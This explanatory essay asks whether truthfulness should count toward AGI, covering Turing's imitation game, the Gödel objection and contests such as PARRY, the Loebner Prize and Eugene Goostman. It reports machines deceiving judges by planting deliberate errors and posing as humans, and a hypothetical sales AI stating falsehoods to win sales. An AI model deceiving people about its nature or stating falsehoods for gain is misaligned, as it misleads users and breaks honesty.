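# Should truthfulness count when a machine is judged to be AGI?

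## What do "AGI", "truthful" and "human-like" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad cognitive ability, usually at or above human level, unlike narrow systems such as chess programs, which do one kind of thing well. Researchers disagree about the threshold for AGI and whether any existing system has met it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that people who think AGI has arrived and people who think it is decades away often argue from overlapping evidence.

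An early use of the term "artificial general intelligence", perhaps the first, is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about how self-replicating factories and advanced AI might upset the military balance between great powers. The term did not spread from that paper. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests, so the name implied a comparison with people.

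"Human-level" describes how well a machine performs compared with people, while "human-like" describes how closely the way it works, including the mistakes it makes, resembles the way people do. A machine that never misremembered a date would be above human level at recalling dates but not very human-like.

Neither comparison is precise. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that "human" is not a fixed standard, since people differ in schooling, culture and available tools, and that people fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. On this view, "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. Aguilera Briones objects more mildly that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" hides at least three choices: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Another choice,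 which is easy to miss, is whether the machine must match human mistakes too.

### The argument

That choice gives rise to a puzzle, which fits into a short argument:

1. Whether a machine is AGI depends on how closely its thinking resembles human thinking.
2. Human thinking is often false.
3. So a machine can often be wrong and still be AGI, and truthfulness is no part of the test.
4. A machine that was hardly ever wrong would resemble people less, so truthfulness may even count against it.

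Premise 1 is a claim about how people judge machines. Its best-known support is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human questioner cannot tell it from a person. Other evidence that bears on the premise includes what Turing wrote about machines that make mistakes, the results of contests modelled on his test, and the definitions and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that researchers use today. If these definitions and benchmarks measure what a machine can do and not whether it resembles a person, premise 1 is out of date.

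How plausible Premise 2 is depends on what "often" means. People do misremember, repeat what they have heard, and worry about broken mirrors. But some philosophers argue that a creature wrong about most things would have no thoughts at all. If they are right, true beliefs about ordinary things like rain, chairs and breakfast far outnumber people's errors. Experiments can settle the separate question of how far machines trained on human text have picked up these errors.

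Step 3 also does not follow from premise 2, because being wrong is different from not trying to be right. Humans are ordinarily fallible, meaning that they are prone to error but still aim at the right answer. People often misspell words, but that does not show that spelling isn't part of literacy.

Step 4 is the boldest because it needs human errors themselves, not just the abilities that come with them, to be a mark of intelligence. Some of the evidence concerns whether human-like mistakes reveal anything about the process that produced them. Other evidence concerns hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models make without support from their evidence, which some people take as proof that general intelligence is missing. Someone could accept the whole argument and still want truthful machines for reasons unrelated to the definition of AGI.

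### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

In the argument, "wrong" covers several failings. Suppose someone asks four people for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. The first sincerely says Sydney. The second knows the answer is Canberra but says Sydney to win a bet. The third is unsure and declines to answer. The fourth sincerely says "Canberra, 90% sure".

| Reply | Accurate? | Truthful? | Honest? | Calibrated? |
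|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney", sincerely | No | No | Yes | No confidence stated |
| "Sydney", as a lie | No | No | No | No confidence stated |
| Declines | No answer to score | Yes | Yes | No confidence stated |
| "Canberra, 90% sure" | Yes | Yes | Yes | One answer cannot show it |

Accuracy is the share of a speaker's answers that are true. Truthfulness is the disposition to avoid stating falsehoods, which can include staying silent. Honesty is saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated speaker is 90% confident, about nine in ten of their answers should be correct. A single answer, such as naming Canberra as the capital of Australia, can't show whether a speaker is well calibrated.

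Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give the relations among some of these an exact form. For every statement S:

- a system is *truthful* if, whenever it states S, S is true;
- a system is *honest* if, whenever it states S, it believes S;
- a system is *undeluded* if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A speaker who is honest and not deluded is also truthful, because they say what they believe and what they believe is true. Someone who sincerely says that Australia's capital is Sydney is honest but deluded. A single true statement doesn't show that the speaker is both honest and free from delusion, since someone who thinks the capital is Sydney and says "Canberra" to mislead a rival has told the truth by accident. Such accidents should not continue over many statements, which is presumably why Evans and colleagues hold that a fully truthful system is almost certain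 to be honest as well. In practice, they call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods and avoids those it could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false.

They also point out that a machine with no beliefs and no statements satisfies all three conditions perfectly, so truthfulness by itself is no sign of ability. If one student answers every question on an exam and gets 80% right, while another answers only half and gets all of those right, the second student is more truthful. She is also more accurate if the examiner counts only the answers given, but she scores just 50% if the examiner counts every question. If "accuracy" is to stand in for general ability, it has to be measured the second way, or something like it, because otherwise the best strategy is to say very little.

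A judge who has only a transcript can check its statements against the facts. Checking honesty means comparing statements with beliefs, and Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, the systems of 2021 had. They add that a rule against insincerity alone has a loophole. If a system gains by stating a falsehood, training may push it towards believing the falsehood, which it could then state honestly.

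### Where human-likeness comes in

Making machines resemble people is only one of the aims of AI researchers. In a widely used textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig classify the field's aims by two distinctions. The first is whether machines are measured against human performance or against an ideal called rationality, which loosely means doing the right thing. The second is whether the focus is on thought or behaviour. Together these give four aims: thinking humanly, acting humanly, thinking rationally and acting rationally.

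The Turing test measures whether a machine acts humanly. A true answer helps the machine pass only if a person might well give it, and a common human mistake may help more than a correct answer that few people know. Cognitive modelling aims to build programs that think humanly, and treats the program as a theory of the mind. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built an early program called the General Problem Solver, wanted it to do more than solve problems correctly, so they compared the order and timing of its steps with those of human subjects working on the same problems. By this standard, a good model of mental arithmetic must make the mistakes people make, such as forgetting to carry the one.

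The idea of thinking rationally goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms, patterns of argument that lead from correct premises to correct conclusions. It comes closest to a demand for truth, but logic guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. For example, "every country's capital is its largest city" and "Sydney is Australia's largest city" together imply that Sydney is the capital, which is false because the first premise is false.

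Acting rationally means choosing whatever action leads to the best expected outcome under a given objective. Russell and Norvig say this aim has prevailed for most of the field's history. A rational agent benefits greatly from accurate beliefs because it acts on them. But making a statement is also an action, so the agent will choose its statements for their results. Evans and colleagues imagine a system built to sell products, which picks the statements most likely to lead to a sale. Such a system could be right about nearly everything and still be untruthful whenever that helped it make a sale.

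Premise 1 therefore describes two of the four aims, and the field has mostly pursued one of the other two. The premise is still worth keeping because the systems now at the centre of the AGI debate learned by imitation.

A language model is a program that developers usually train in two stages. In the first, they feed it an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, and have it predict the next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that continuation more probable. Nothing in this stage checks whether the text is true, so if people often write a falsehood in some context, a good predictor gives it a high probability there. Evans and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could still output that breaking a mirror brings seven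 years of bad luck, although asking it for accurate answers helped a good deal. In the second stage, people, or programs standing in for them, score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can push a model towards truth if the scorers check for it, or away from truth if they reward whatever earns clicks. Training can thus reward mimicry, and so can testing when the judges ask how human the result seems.

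### What a criterion can do

Truthfulness could "count" in judging AGI in at least four ways. It might be a necessary condition, so that an untruthful machine is not AGI whatever else it can do. It might be a sufficient condition, though nobody believes this, since a machine that only prints "two and two make four" is perfectly truthful. It might be evidence that should raise or lower a judge's confidence without settling the matter. Or it might be a desirable trait that lies outside the definition, as honesty is for accountants. An accountant who falsifies the books is a bad hire but still an accountant, and possibly a gifted one.

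The same question arises for likeness to people, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on the answer. Philosophers have debated this question about the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes several readings, which include that passing is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence, that it is only sufficient, that it is a criterion further facts could defeat, and that it gives probabilistic support for intelligence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing thought passing was sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so he did not treat it as a definition.

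If likeness to humans is sufficient for AGI, step 3 of the argument follows. A machine that closely resembles people, errors included, is then AGI, so truthfulness cannot be a requirement. Step 4 does not follow, because a machine too accurate to pass for a person may still qualify as AGI in another way.

If human likeness is necessary, step 4 follows, because a machine with every human ability and none of the human errors would be disqualified for lacking the errors. Critics have long called the Turing test chauvinistic for roughly this reason. Intelligent creatures might fail it because they live differently from people, or because they refuse to pretend, as a strictly truthful machine would. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, these objections count against the test only if passing it is supposed to be necessary for intelligence.

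Defending the necessary reading requires a particular view of what "thinking" means. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares human beings to the metre stick in Paris, which once fixed the meaning of "metre". Perhaps human beings fix the meaning of "thinking" in the same way. The stick could not be the wrong length, and if people are the standard in that sense, it is hard to call their habits of thought defects. But if people are only the clearest example of thinkers so far, their errors are flaws in the example, and a machine without those errors is no worse a thinker.

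The evidential reading is the most plausible of these, and it leaves step 4 a small foothold. Write H for "this machine is generally intelligent" and E for "it passes as human". A judge's starting confidence in H is a weighted average of two others:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

If passing raises the probability of H above that average, failing must lower it below, but the two shifts can differ greatly in size. In an invented example, a judge starts out 50% confident that a machine is generally intelligent. 20% of generally intelligent machines would pass as human, the others being too quick, too accurate or unwilling to pretend, and 1% of unintelligent machines would pass through luck or trickery. A pass then raises the judge's confidence to about 95%, while a failure lowers it only to about 45%, so a machine that fails because it is right too often loses very little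 of the judge's confidence. The figures also depend on how demanding the test is. Fooling novices once in a short conversation is much weaker evidence than doing well over many long sessions with skilled questioners.

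## What did Turing say about machines that make mistakes?

The Turing test comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), a paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. The paper begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing thought that answering it by the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a question about a guessing game.

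Turing wrote about machine error in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), a 1947 lecture, a 1948 report, and radio talks in 1951 and 1952. He claims that an intelligent machine may make mistakes, and that a machine playing the imitation game should make them on purpose. His reasons for the two claims have little in common, though the claims are easy to confuse.

### The imitation game

The game starts without a machine:

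1. A man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) take part. C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman.
2. C puts questions to both of them, and they reply in typewriting so that their voices give nothing away.
3. The man tries to make C choose wrongly. If C asks about his hair, he may describe a woman's haircut.
4. The woman tries to help C. Turing thought that her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can add that she is the real woman, but this gains her nothing, because the man can type the same words.
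5. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether C will go wrong as often as before.

Later in the paper a man takes the part of B, which suggests that the machine has to pass for a human being, not specifically a woman. Jack Copeland (2004), in his introduction to Turing's paper, prefers this reading and cites Turing's broadcasts in support. In 1951 Turing spoke of a computer imitating a brain, and in 1952 of a machine pretending to be a man. On Copeland's account, the game between the man and the woman still supplies the score that the machine has to match.

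In Turing's game, the machine takes the part of the player who misleads C, and its opponent is the honest player. If C asks the machine whether it is a machine, it loses the game by answering truthfully. C cannot demand practical demonstrations, so the players may brag about their strength or heroism as much as they like. Turing thought a machine was unlikely to do better with a strategy other than copying a person, and he assumed that the best strategy is to give the answers a person would naturally give.

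### A wrong sum

Turing gave some sample questions and answers. Asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong; the correct sum is 105721. Given a chess position with two kings and a rook, it waits 15 seconds and finds the move that gives checkmate.

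The correct answer is 105721. The printed one is too small by exactly 100, an error a person could easily make by forgetting to add a carried 1. Working from the right, 7 + 4 = 11, so the person writes 1 and carries 1. Then 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so they write 2 and carry 1. The next column should be 9 + 7 + 1 = 17, but if they forget the carried 1, they get 16 and write 6 instead of 7. The remaining columns are correct.

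The slip is probably deliberate, because it is the kind a person would make, it follows a pause like a person's, and Turing recommends planting such errors later in the paper. But he does not comment on it, so it could be a misprint or his own mistake.

Turing makes this recommendation in his reply to people who say there will always be something a machine cannot do. The examples he lists include falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes. He finds the claim that machines cannot make mistakes curious, and is tempted to ask whether they are any the worse for not making them. He would hardly ask this if he thought error was itself a mark of intelligence.

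Turing then suggests, more charitably, that the critics may mean C could expose the machine by setting it arithmetic, because it would be far too accurate. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to confuse C. In the 1952 broadcast he allowed the machine similar tricks, such as waiting a little before it answered and making spelling mistakes.

A convincing mistake takes some skill to produce. C might well believe that a person had added those numbers and got 105621, but not 12. A programmer could, for example, have the machine add column by column and occasionally drop a carried digit. The program would then need both a correct method of addition and a model of how people get it wrong. Turing adds that a mechanical fault would probably show up as a badly chosen mistake.

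His clearest example has a digital computer imitating another machine. A differential analyser was a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities, and its answers were slightly imprecise. Suppose that C asks for the value of π, which is about 3.1416. To pass for a differential analyser, the computer could choose at random among five values:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
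|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 55% | 19% | 6% |

The computer could give 3.14, the best two-decimal answer, every time, but then it would stand out. To imitate well, it has to give a worse answer 45% of the time, which doesn't make it a better calculator.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing also thought that people who say "machines cannot make mistakes" are confusing two kinds of error. A machine makes an *error of functioning* when a mechanical or electrical fault causes it to behave differently from how it was designed to. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions that by definition never break down, so in this sense it is true that machines cannot make mistakes. A machine can make an *error of conclusion* only when its output has a meaning, such as when it types equations or English sentences. A machine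 could be built to type "0 = 1" repeatedly, and it would be making errors of conclusion even if every part worked perfectly.

A less silly example is a machine that reasons by induction, drawing general conclusions from particular cases. Such a machine is bound to be wrong sometimes, because any finite set of observations fits many rules that lead to different predictions. Suppose it has seen the numbers 2, 4 and 8. It may conclude that each number is double the one before and predict 16. But the numbers may come from adding 2, then 4, then 6, which makes the next one 14. The machine has not malfunctioned, and a better-built copy would make the same prediction. It could avoid the risk only by never predicting anything. Turing's human example is the English child who concludes that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

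Turing's definition of an error of conclusion is too broad in one respect. It covers any false sentence the machine types, so it includes the planted answer 105621, even though the machine concluded nothing false. Evans and colleagues would call a machine that reaches a false conclusion by induction honest but deluded, and one that plants a wrong sum dishonest but not deluded. Both descriptions assume that it makes sense to speak of the machine's beliefs. Induction explains why a machine that is trying to answer correctly sometimes gets it wrong, but not why a machine would give a wrong answer on purpose.

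Near the end of the paper, Turing suggests a way to get human-like mistakes without programming them in. Instead of programming an adult mind, engineers could program something like a child's mind and teach it, partly through rewards and punishments. In the original printing, he says that "human fallibility" is then likely to be "omitted" naturally. Copeland takes "omitted" to be a misprint, and the context supports him, because Turing goes on to say that learned processes never give completely certain results. If they did, nobody could unlearn them. He must have meant that a taught machine would become fallible without special coaching. He doesn't reconcile this with the earlier passage about deliberate mistakes. Perhaps that passage concerns a machine with exact arithmetic programmed in, which would have to hide its accuracy, while a machine that had learned arithmetic as children do would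 have less accuracy to hide.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Turing's main defence of machines that make mistakes is his reply to an objection from mathematics. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough to express arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof, and it is consistent if it never yields a contradiction. Turing later proved a related result about machines. A simplified version shows how Turing's result works.

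Suppose a machine M answers questions of the form "Will this machine ever answer Yes?" An engineer builds another machine, D, that contains a copy of M. D responds to any question by running its copy of M on the question "Will D ever answer Yes?" and then doing the opposite of what M predicts.

- If M answers Yes, D answers No to everything, so M was wrong.
- If M answers No, D answers Yes, so M was wrong.
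- If M never answers, D waits for ever and never answers Yes. The correct answer is No, but M has not given it.

So M must either give a wrong answer or give none. Suppose a mathematician is sure that M never gives wrong answers. She can work out that M will not answer this question, and so that the correct answer is No. She has then answered a question that M cannot, and the objection is that people will always have this advantage over machines.

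In his 1947 lecture, reprinted in Copeland's collection *The Essential Turing* (2004), Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. He said its engineers could let it occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Human mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, and people overlook this and give them another chance, but they would probably not do the same for a machine. Turing concluded that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. He said that several theorems state almost exactly this, but that they don't address how intelligent a machine could be if nobody claimed it was infallible.

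That conclusion is a little stronger than the mathematics supports. The theorem rules out a machine that answers every question of this kind and is always right, but M can still avoid ever being wrong by not answering the questions it cannot settle. An infallible machine would therefore be unintelligent only if intelligence required answering all of them, and human mathematicians leave plenty of questions open. The difference matters here because a machine can decline to answer and still be truthful, though it could not get a perfect exam score that way.

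In his report of 1948 Turing put the point more carefully. The objection assumes that the machine must not make mistakes, and this is "not a requirement for intelligence". He illustrated it with a story about Carl Friedrich Gauss, later one of the great mathematicians, as a schoolboy. The teacher asks for 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, and Gauss immediately writes down 483. He has noticed that the numbers go up in steps of 3, so there are 14 of them, and their average is halfway between 15 and 54:

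14 × (15 + 54) / 2 = 483

A foolish teacher might call this a mistake, because Gauss should have added 18 to 15, then added 21, and so on. Turing then imagines a real mistake. The teacher sets several sums of this type, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. The numbers go up in steps of 11, except that the ninth is 112 instead of 111. If Gauss misses this and uses his shortcut, he gets 1887, but the right answer is 1888. Less intelligent children, who add the numbers one at a time, would be unlikely to make that mistake.

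Gauss makes the mistake because he has seen a pattern that the others have not. He deserves credit for seeing the pattern, not for the mistake, since he would have done better if he had also spotted the 112. In the radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, from about 1951, Turing extended the point to mathematicians in general. He thought that those who sometimes find an entirely new method cannot avoid also making mistakes, and remarked that the most reliable people seldom find one.

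The 1950 paper adds two shorter replies. The first is that people give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistake. The second is that a person who catches one machine in a mistake has beaten only that machine, and there may be cleverer machines that would not make the same mistake.

### Lucas, Penrose and the consistency of mathematicians

The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, turned the objection into an argument that minds are not machines at all:

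1. Every machine is a physical version of some formal system.
2. For any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. People can see that this formula is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later endorsed a version of this argument. Copeland notes in *The Essential Turing* that Lucas was happy to conclude that science can never fully explain the mind, while Penrose seems to think physics can explain it in the end.

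An engineer could add the missing formula to the machine as a new axiom, but the improved machine would then have a missing formula of its own. Turing also pointed out that a person can beat only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that a person who can beat any machine someone specifies can beat all of them. Lucas is right that the person doesn't need to beat them all at once, because one difference per machine is enough to show that a mind differs from every machine.

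Lucas's main difficulty is the word "consistent" in step 2. A person can see that the formula is true only if she knows that the machine is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that the machine can also prove "if I am consistent, this formula is true", so the person knows more than the machine only if she can show that it is consistent. And if the machine is meant to be a model of her own mind, she has to know that she is consistent herself. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several objections to Lucas based on this point. Perhaps nobody can show that human minds are consistent, or perhaps they are inconsistent. Careful reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

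Lucas answers in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that human inconsistency is like the occasional malfunction of a machine. People contradict themselves, but they don't go on to assert everything. A machine that was inconsistent in normal operation would, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a system accepts both "it is raining" and "it is not raining". From "it is raining" it can derive "it is raining or the moon is cheese", and since it also accepts that it is not raining, it can conclude that the moon is cheese.

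In Turing's terms, Lucas treats human contradictions as errors of functioning. But they may well be errors of conclusion, which the mind produces when it is working normally. Frege was not ill or distracted when he chose axioms that turned out to be contradictory. People can contradict themselves without asserting everything, perhaps because they don't derive everything that logic permits. An engineer could build a machine that is limited in the same way, and it would remain useful with a contradiction in its memory.

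A critic named Hutton objected that requiring people to be consistent amounts to requiring them to be infallible, since there is always some chance that a mind will accept two incompatible propositions. Lucas, in *This Gödel is killing me*, replied that Hutton assigns these chances without considering what the mind has already accepted. People check new claims against old ones, and Lucas denied that his argument required them to be infallible. This checking makes contradictions rarer, but a single contradiction in what a person accepts after reflection is enough to make her inconsistent. Turing's reply therefore still holds. If the machine must be free of contradiction, the mathematician should be held to the same standard, and nobody knows whether she meets it.

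### A definition of thinking, or a sign of it?

None of this relies on the imitation game. The game's relevance here depends on what Turing thought a win would prove. Copeland quotes the philosopher Ned Block, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French as saying that Turing defined thinking as success in the game, and argues that they are mistaken.

His main evidence is an objection that Turing raises against himself. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but that would not show that he cannot think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but be too unlike a person ever to pass for one. Turing calls this objection very strong, and replies only that it need not worry anyone if some machine does succeed in the game. That reply makes sense if success is a sufficient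 sign of thinking, but it could not defend a definition of thinking, because Turing concedes that something could think and still fail.

Copeland's reading fits the texts better than the alternative, though there is some evidence against it. Turing described his new question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", and called the original too meaningless to deserve discussion. This can suggest that he took thinking to be nothing more than success in the game. But he also admitted that people would disagree about whether the replacement was a good one, which would be an odd thing to say about a definition he was free to choose. In the 1952 broadcast he said outright that he was not trying to define thinking.

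It also bears on a well-known objection. In 1956 the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine with a gigantic table of every conversation that could take place in the time allowed, with a suitable reply at each point. The machine would pass just by looking up its replies, but presumably it would not be thinking. If Turing had offered a definition, this would refute him, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. Copeland answers that Turing needed only the claim that whatever passes in the actual world thinks, and nobody in the actual world could store or search such a table. He finds a hint of this in the 1952 broadcast, where the mathematician Max Newman remarked that a computer could find the best move in chess by working through every variation, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing agreed that time was the real technical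 difficulty.

In *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), the philosopher James Moor defended the weaker claim that good performance in the game is inductive evidence that a machine thinks. Later evidence could overturn the verdict. His view deals with the table more simply, since anyone who found it inside the machine would change their mind. Moor's view is easier to defend, though Copeland's reading is closer to what Turing wrote. It may be a mistake to read Turing's wording too closely. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him writing the paper quickly and giggling as he read parts of it aloud, and thought it was meant more as propaganda than as deep philosophy.

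On both readings, a machine could think without passing the test, so Turing offers less support than his reputation suggests for the idea that a machine must resemble people to count as intelligent.

### Tolerating error and faking it

Turing argued for tolerating error because of how learning and reasoning work. A machine that generalises from limited evidence will sometimes be wrong, and so will one that tries new methods on hard problems. This is true whether or not anyone compares the machine with a person.

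Turing's case for faking errors depends on how the game is scored. The machine gives the wrong answer, 105621, because the interrogator, C, is trying to identify the human. If C were trying to pick the better mathematician, the same answer would count against the machine, even though its abilities would be the same. Later contests based on the game also rewarded machines for seeming human.

Even in the game, mistakes can help a machine only a little. To answer critics who thought that a machine might produce a poem without understanding it, Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which tests whether a student has understood something or learned it parrot-fashion. In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well in the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would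 scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate objects that the phrase means a typical winter's day. The candidate does well because these answers are right about poetry and about people. A few spelling mistakes might make it seem more human, but they would not make up for wrong answers.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing hoped that a machine that makes mistakes would still produce output that deserved about as much attention as a human mind's. For this, he expected it to make true statements more often than false ones, although he did not think he could make the requirement exact. It would not be enough for the machine to make every true statement sooner or later, because a machine that worked through all possible statements would do that too. Turing thought such a machine's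 verdicts would be worthless, since it would probably produce true and false statements about equally often.

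## Have imitation contests rewarded false answers?

A machine playing Turing's game has to mislead the judge about being a machine, since it loses if it admits this. Whether other false or evasive answers help depends on the judges, the questions they may ask, and the sort of person the machine claims to be. Programmers have had their machines pose as a paranoid patient, a joker, a foreign schoolboy and a terse teenager.

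### PARRY, the paranoid patient

In the early 1970s Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, and his colleagues wrote PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews…*, explain how it dealt with each sentence from the interviewer:

1. PARRY searches the sentence for patterns of words that its authors have classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. "You belong in a hospital" is malevolent, and "I would like to help you" is benevolent.
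2. It adjusts three numbers, labelled fear, anger and mistrust. Insults raise anger, threats raise fear, and mistrust rises with both. Kind or neutral remarks bring the numbers down.
3. It picks a prewritten reply to suit the topic and the current numbers. If anger is high, the reply might be "Do you know what you are doing?"
4. If it recognises nothing in the sentence, it asks what the interviewer means, carries on with the topic or changes the subject.

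Eight psychiatrists each interviewed the program PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype. Colby's team did not tell them beforehand that either patient might be a program. The team then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which patient was the program. The 41 who replied did about as well as they would have by guessing, with 21 right. So did the 67 computer scientists who answered the same question, with 32 right.

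PARRY's misunderstandings did little to hurt its imitation of a paranoid patient, because they looked like symptoms. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) includes an interview in which a psychiatrist asked PARRY whether it had been actively trying to avoid the underworld. PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't answer the question, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer. Earlier, PARRY had answered a question with another question, and the psychiatrist called this evasiveness characteristic of paranoia.

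Colby's team also tested RANDOM-PARRY, a deliberately bad program that chose among PARRY's replies at random, whatever the interviewer had said. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of real patients, 34 correctly identified the machine and 35 were wrong. Colby concluded that a test is weak if a random program can pass it.

The psychiatrists could still see that something was wrong with RANDOM-PARRY's answers, but they could not tell whether it came from an illness or a program. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1975) gives average ratings for "thought disorder" on a scale from 0 to 9. Patients scored 2.99, PARRY 3.78 and RANDOM-PARRY 5.94.

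PARRY's falsehoods served a purpose outside the contest. Colby was modelling paranoia, so the program was supposed to express false beliefs, such as those about the Mafia. But this also made it unusually hard to identify as a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, criticized the experiment by satirically proposing a simulated patient that never responded, which could run on a typewriter without a computer.

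The set-up also protected PARRY from detection. The interviewers had no reason to look for a machine, and the people who were looking for one could only read transcripts. Colby and Hilf admitted that their program would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could interview it themselves.

### The first Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, set up a yearly prize for the program that seemed most human. The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Shieber (1994) describes it from a referee's point of view in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

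The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so they limited each candidate, human or machine, to one topic of its own choice. Judges had to keep to that topic and chat naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers found ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science. Six programs took part. Equipment failures cut the human candidates from four to two, and each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked the eight candidates from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people.

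On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. The best program was Joseph Weintraub's, on the topic of "whimsical conversation". Five of the ten judges took it for a person, and it won $1,500. A program by Colby about relationship problems fooled two judges, and a simulated seven-year-old fooled one. The judges took a program for a person in 8 of 60 verdicts, or 13%.

Weintraub's program relied heavily on repeating the judge's words with the pronouns changed, a trick from ELIZA, the chatbot Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. When a judge complained that the program was being difficult and added "aren't you?", it asked what made the judge think so and ended with "aren't i?" A program that claimed to discuss Burgundy wines would have failed with such replies, but in whimsical conversation a remark need not follow from the last one. Shieber calls it "PARRY's finesse" when a programmer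 chooses a character from whom people expect nonsense.

The contest's rules made the finesse hard to expose. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, but both methods broke the rule against trickery.

Three judges decided that Cynthia Clay, a human candidate who talked about Shakespeare, was a machine. At least one thought that no human would know so much about him. Clay was answering as herself, and she lost votes because her answers were good. Her answers may also have won votes for a program. The organisers had told the judges that at least two candidates were human, and only two were, so a judge who followed the instructions and took Clay for a machine had to count some program as human. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest,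 thought that the instructions could have forced this mistake in at most two cases.

Shieber concluded that the contest had rewarded tricks such as evasion and random typing errors. He compared it to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight in 1492. The winner would have been a man with springs on his shoes, and after 25 years of yearly contests the entrants would still be making bigger springs. The organisers had lifted the limit on topics by 1998, but that year's winning program still played an unusual character. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, it claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and appealing for help over the web.

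### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London and announced that a program, Eugene Goostman, had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. One of the 30 judges wrote in Communications of the ACM that he had five five-minute sessions, and in each he chatted with a person and a chatbot side by side before deciding which was which. Goostman convinced a third of the judges that it was human, up from 25% in 2008 and 29% in 2012, according to the blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014).

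The organisers had set the pass mark at 30%. That figure comes from Turing's forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Turing was predicting progress, and did not say that a machine which fooled 30% of people could think. In his game the machine has to do as well as a human player. If a judge must choose between a person and a perfect imitation, the imitation should win half the time, so Goostman's 33% falls well short. Goostman also fooled only ten of the 30 judges, one more than the nine that would have made exactly 30%.

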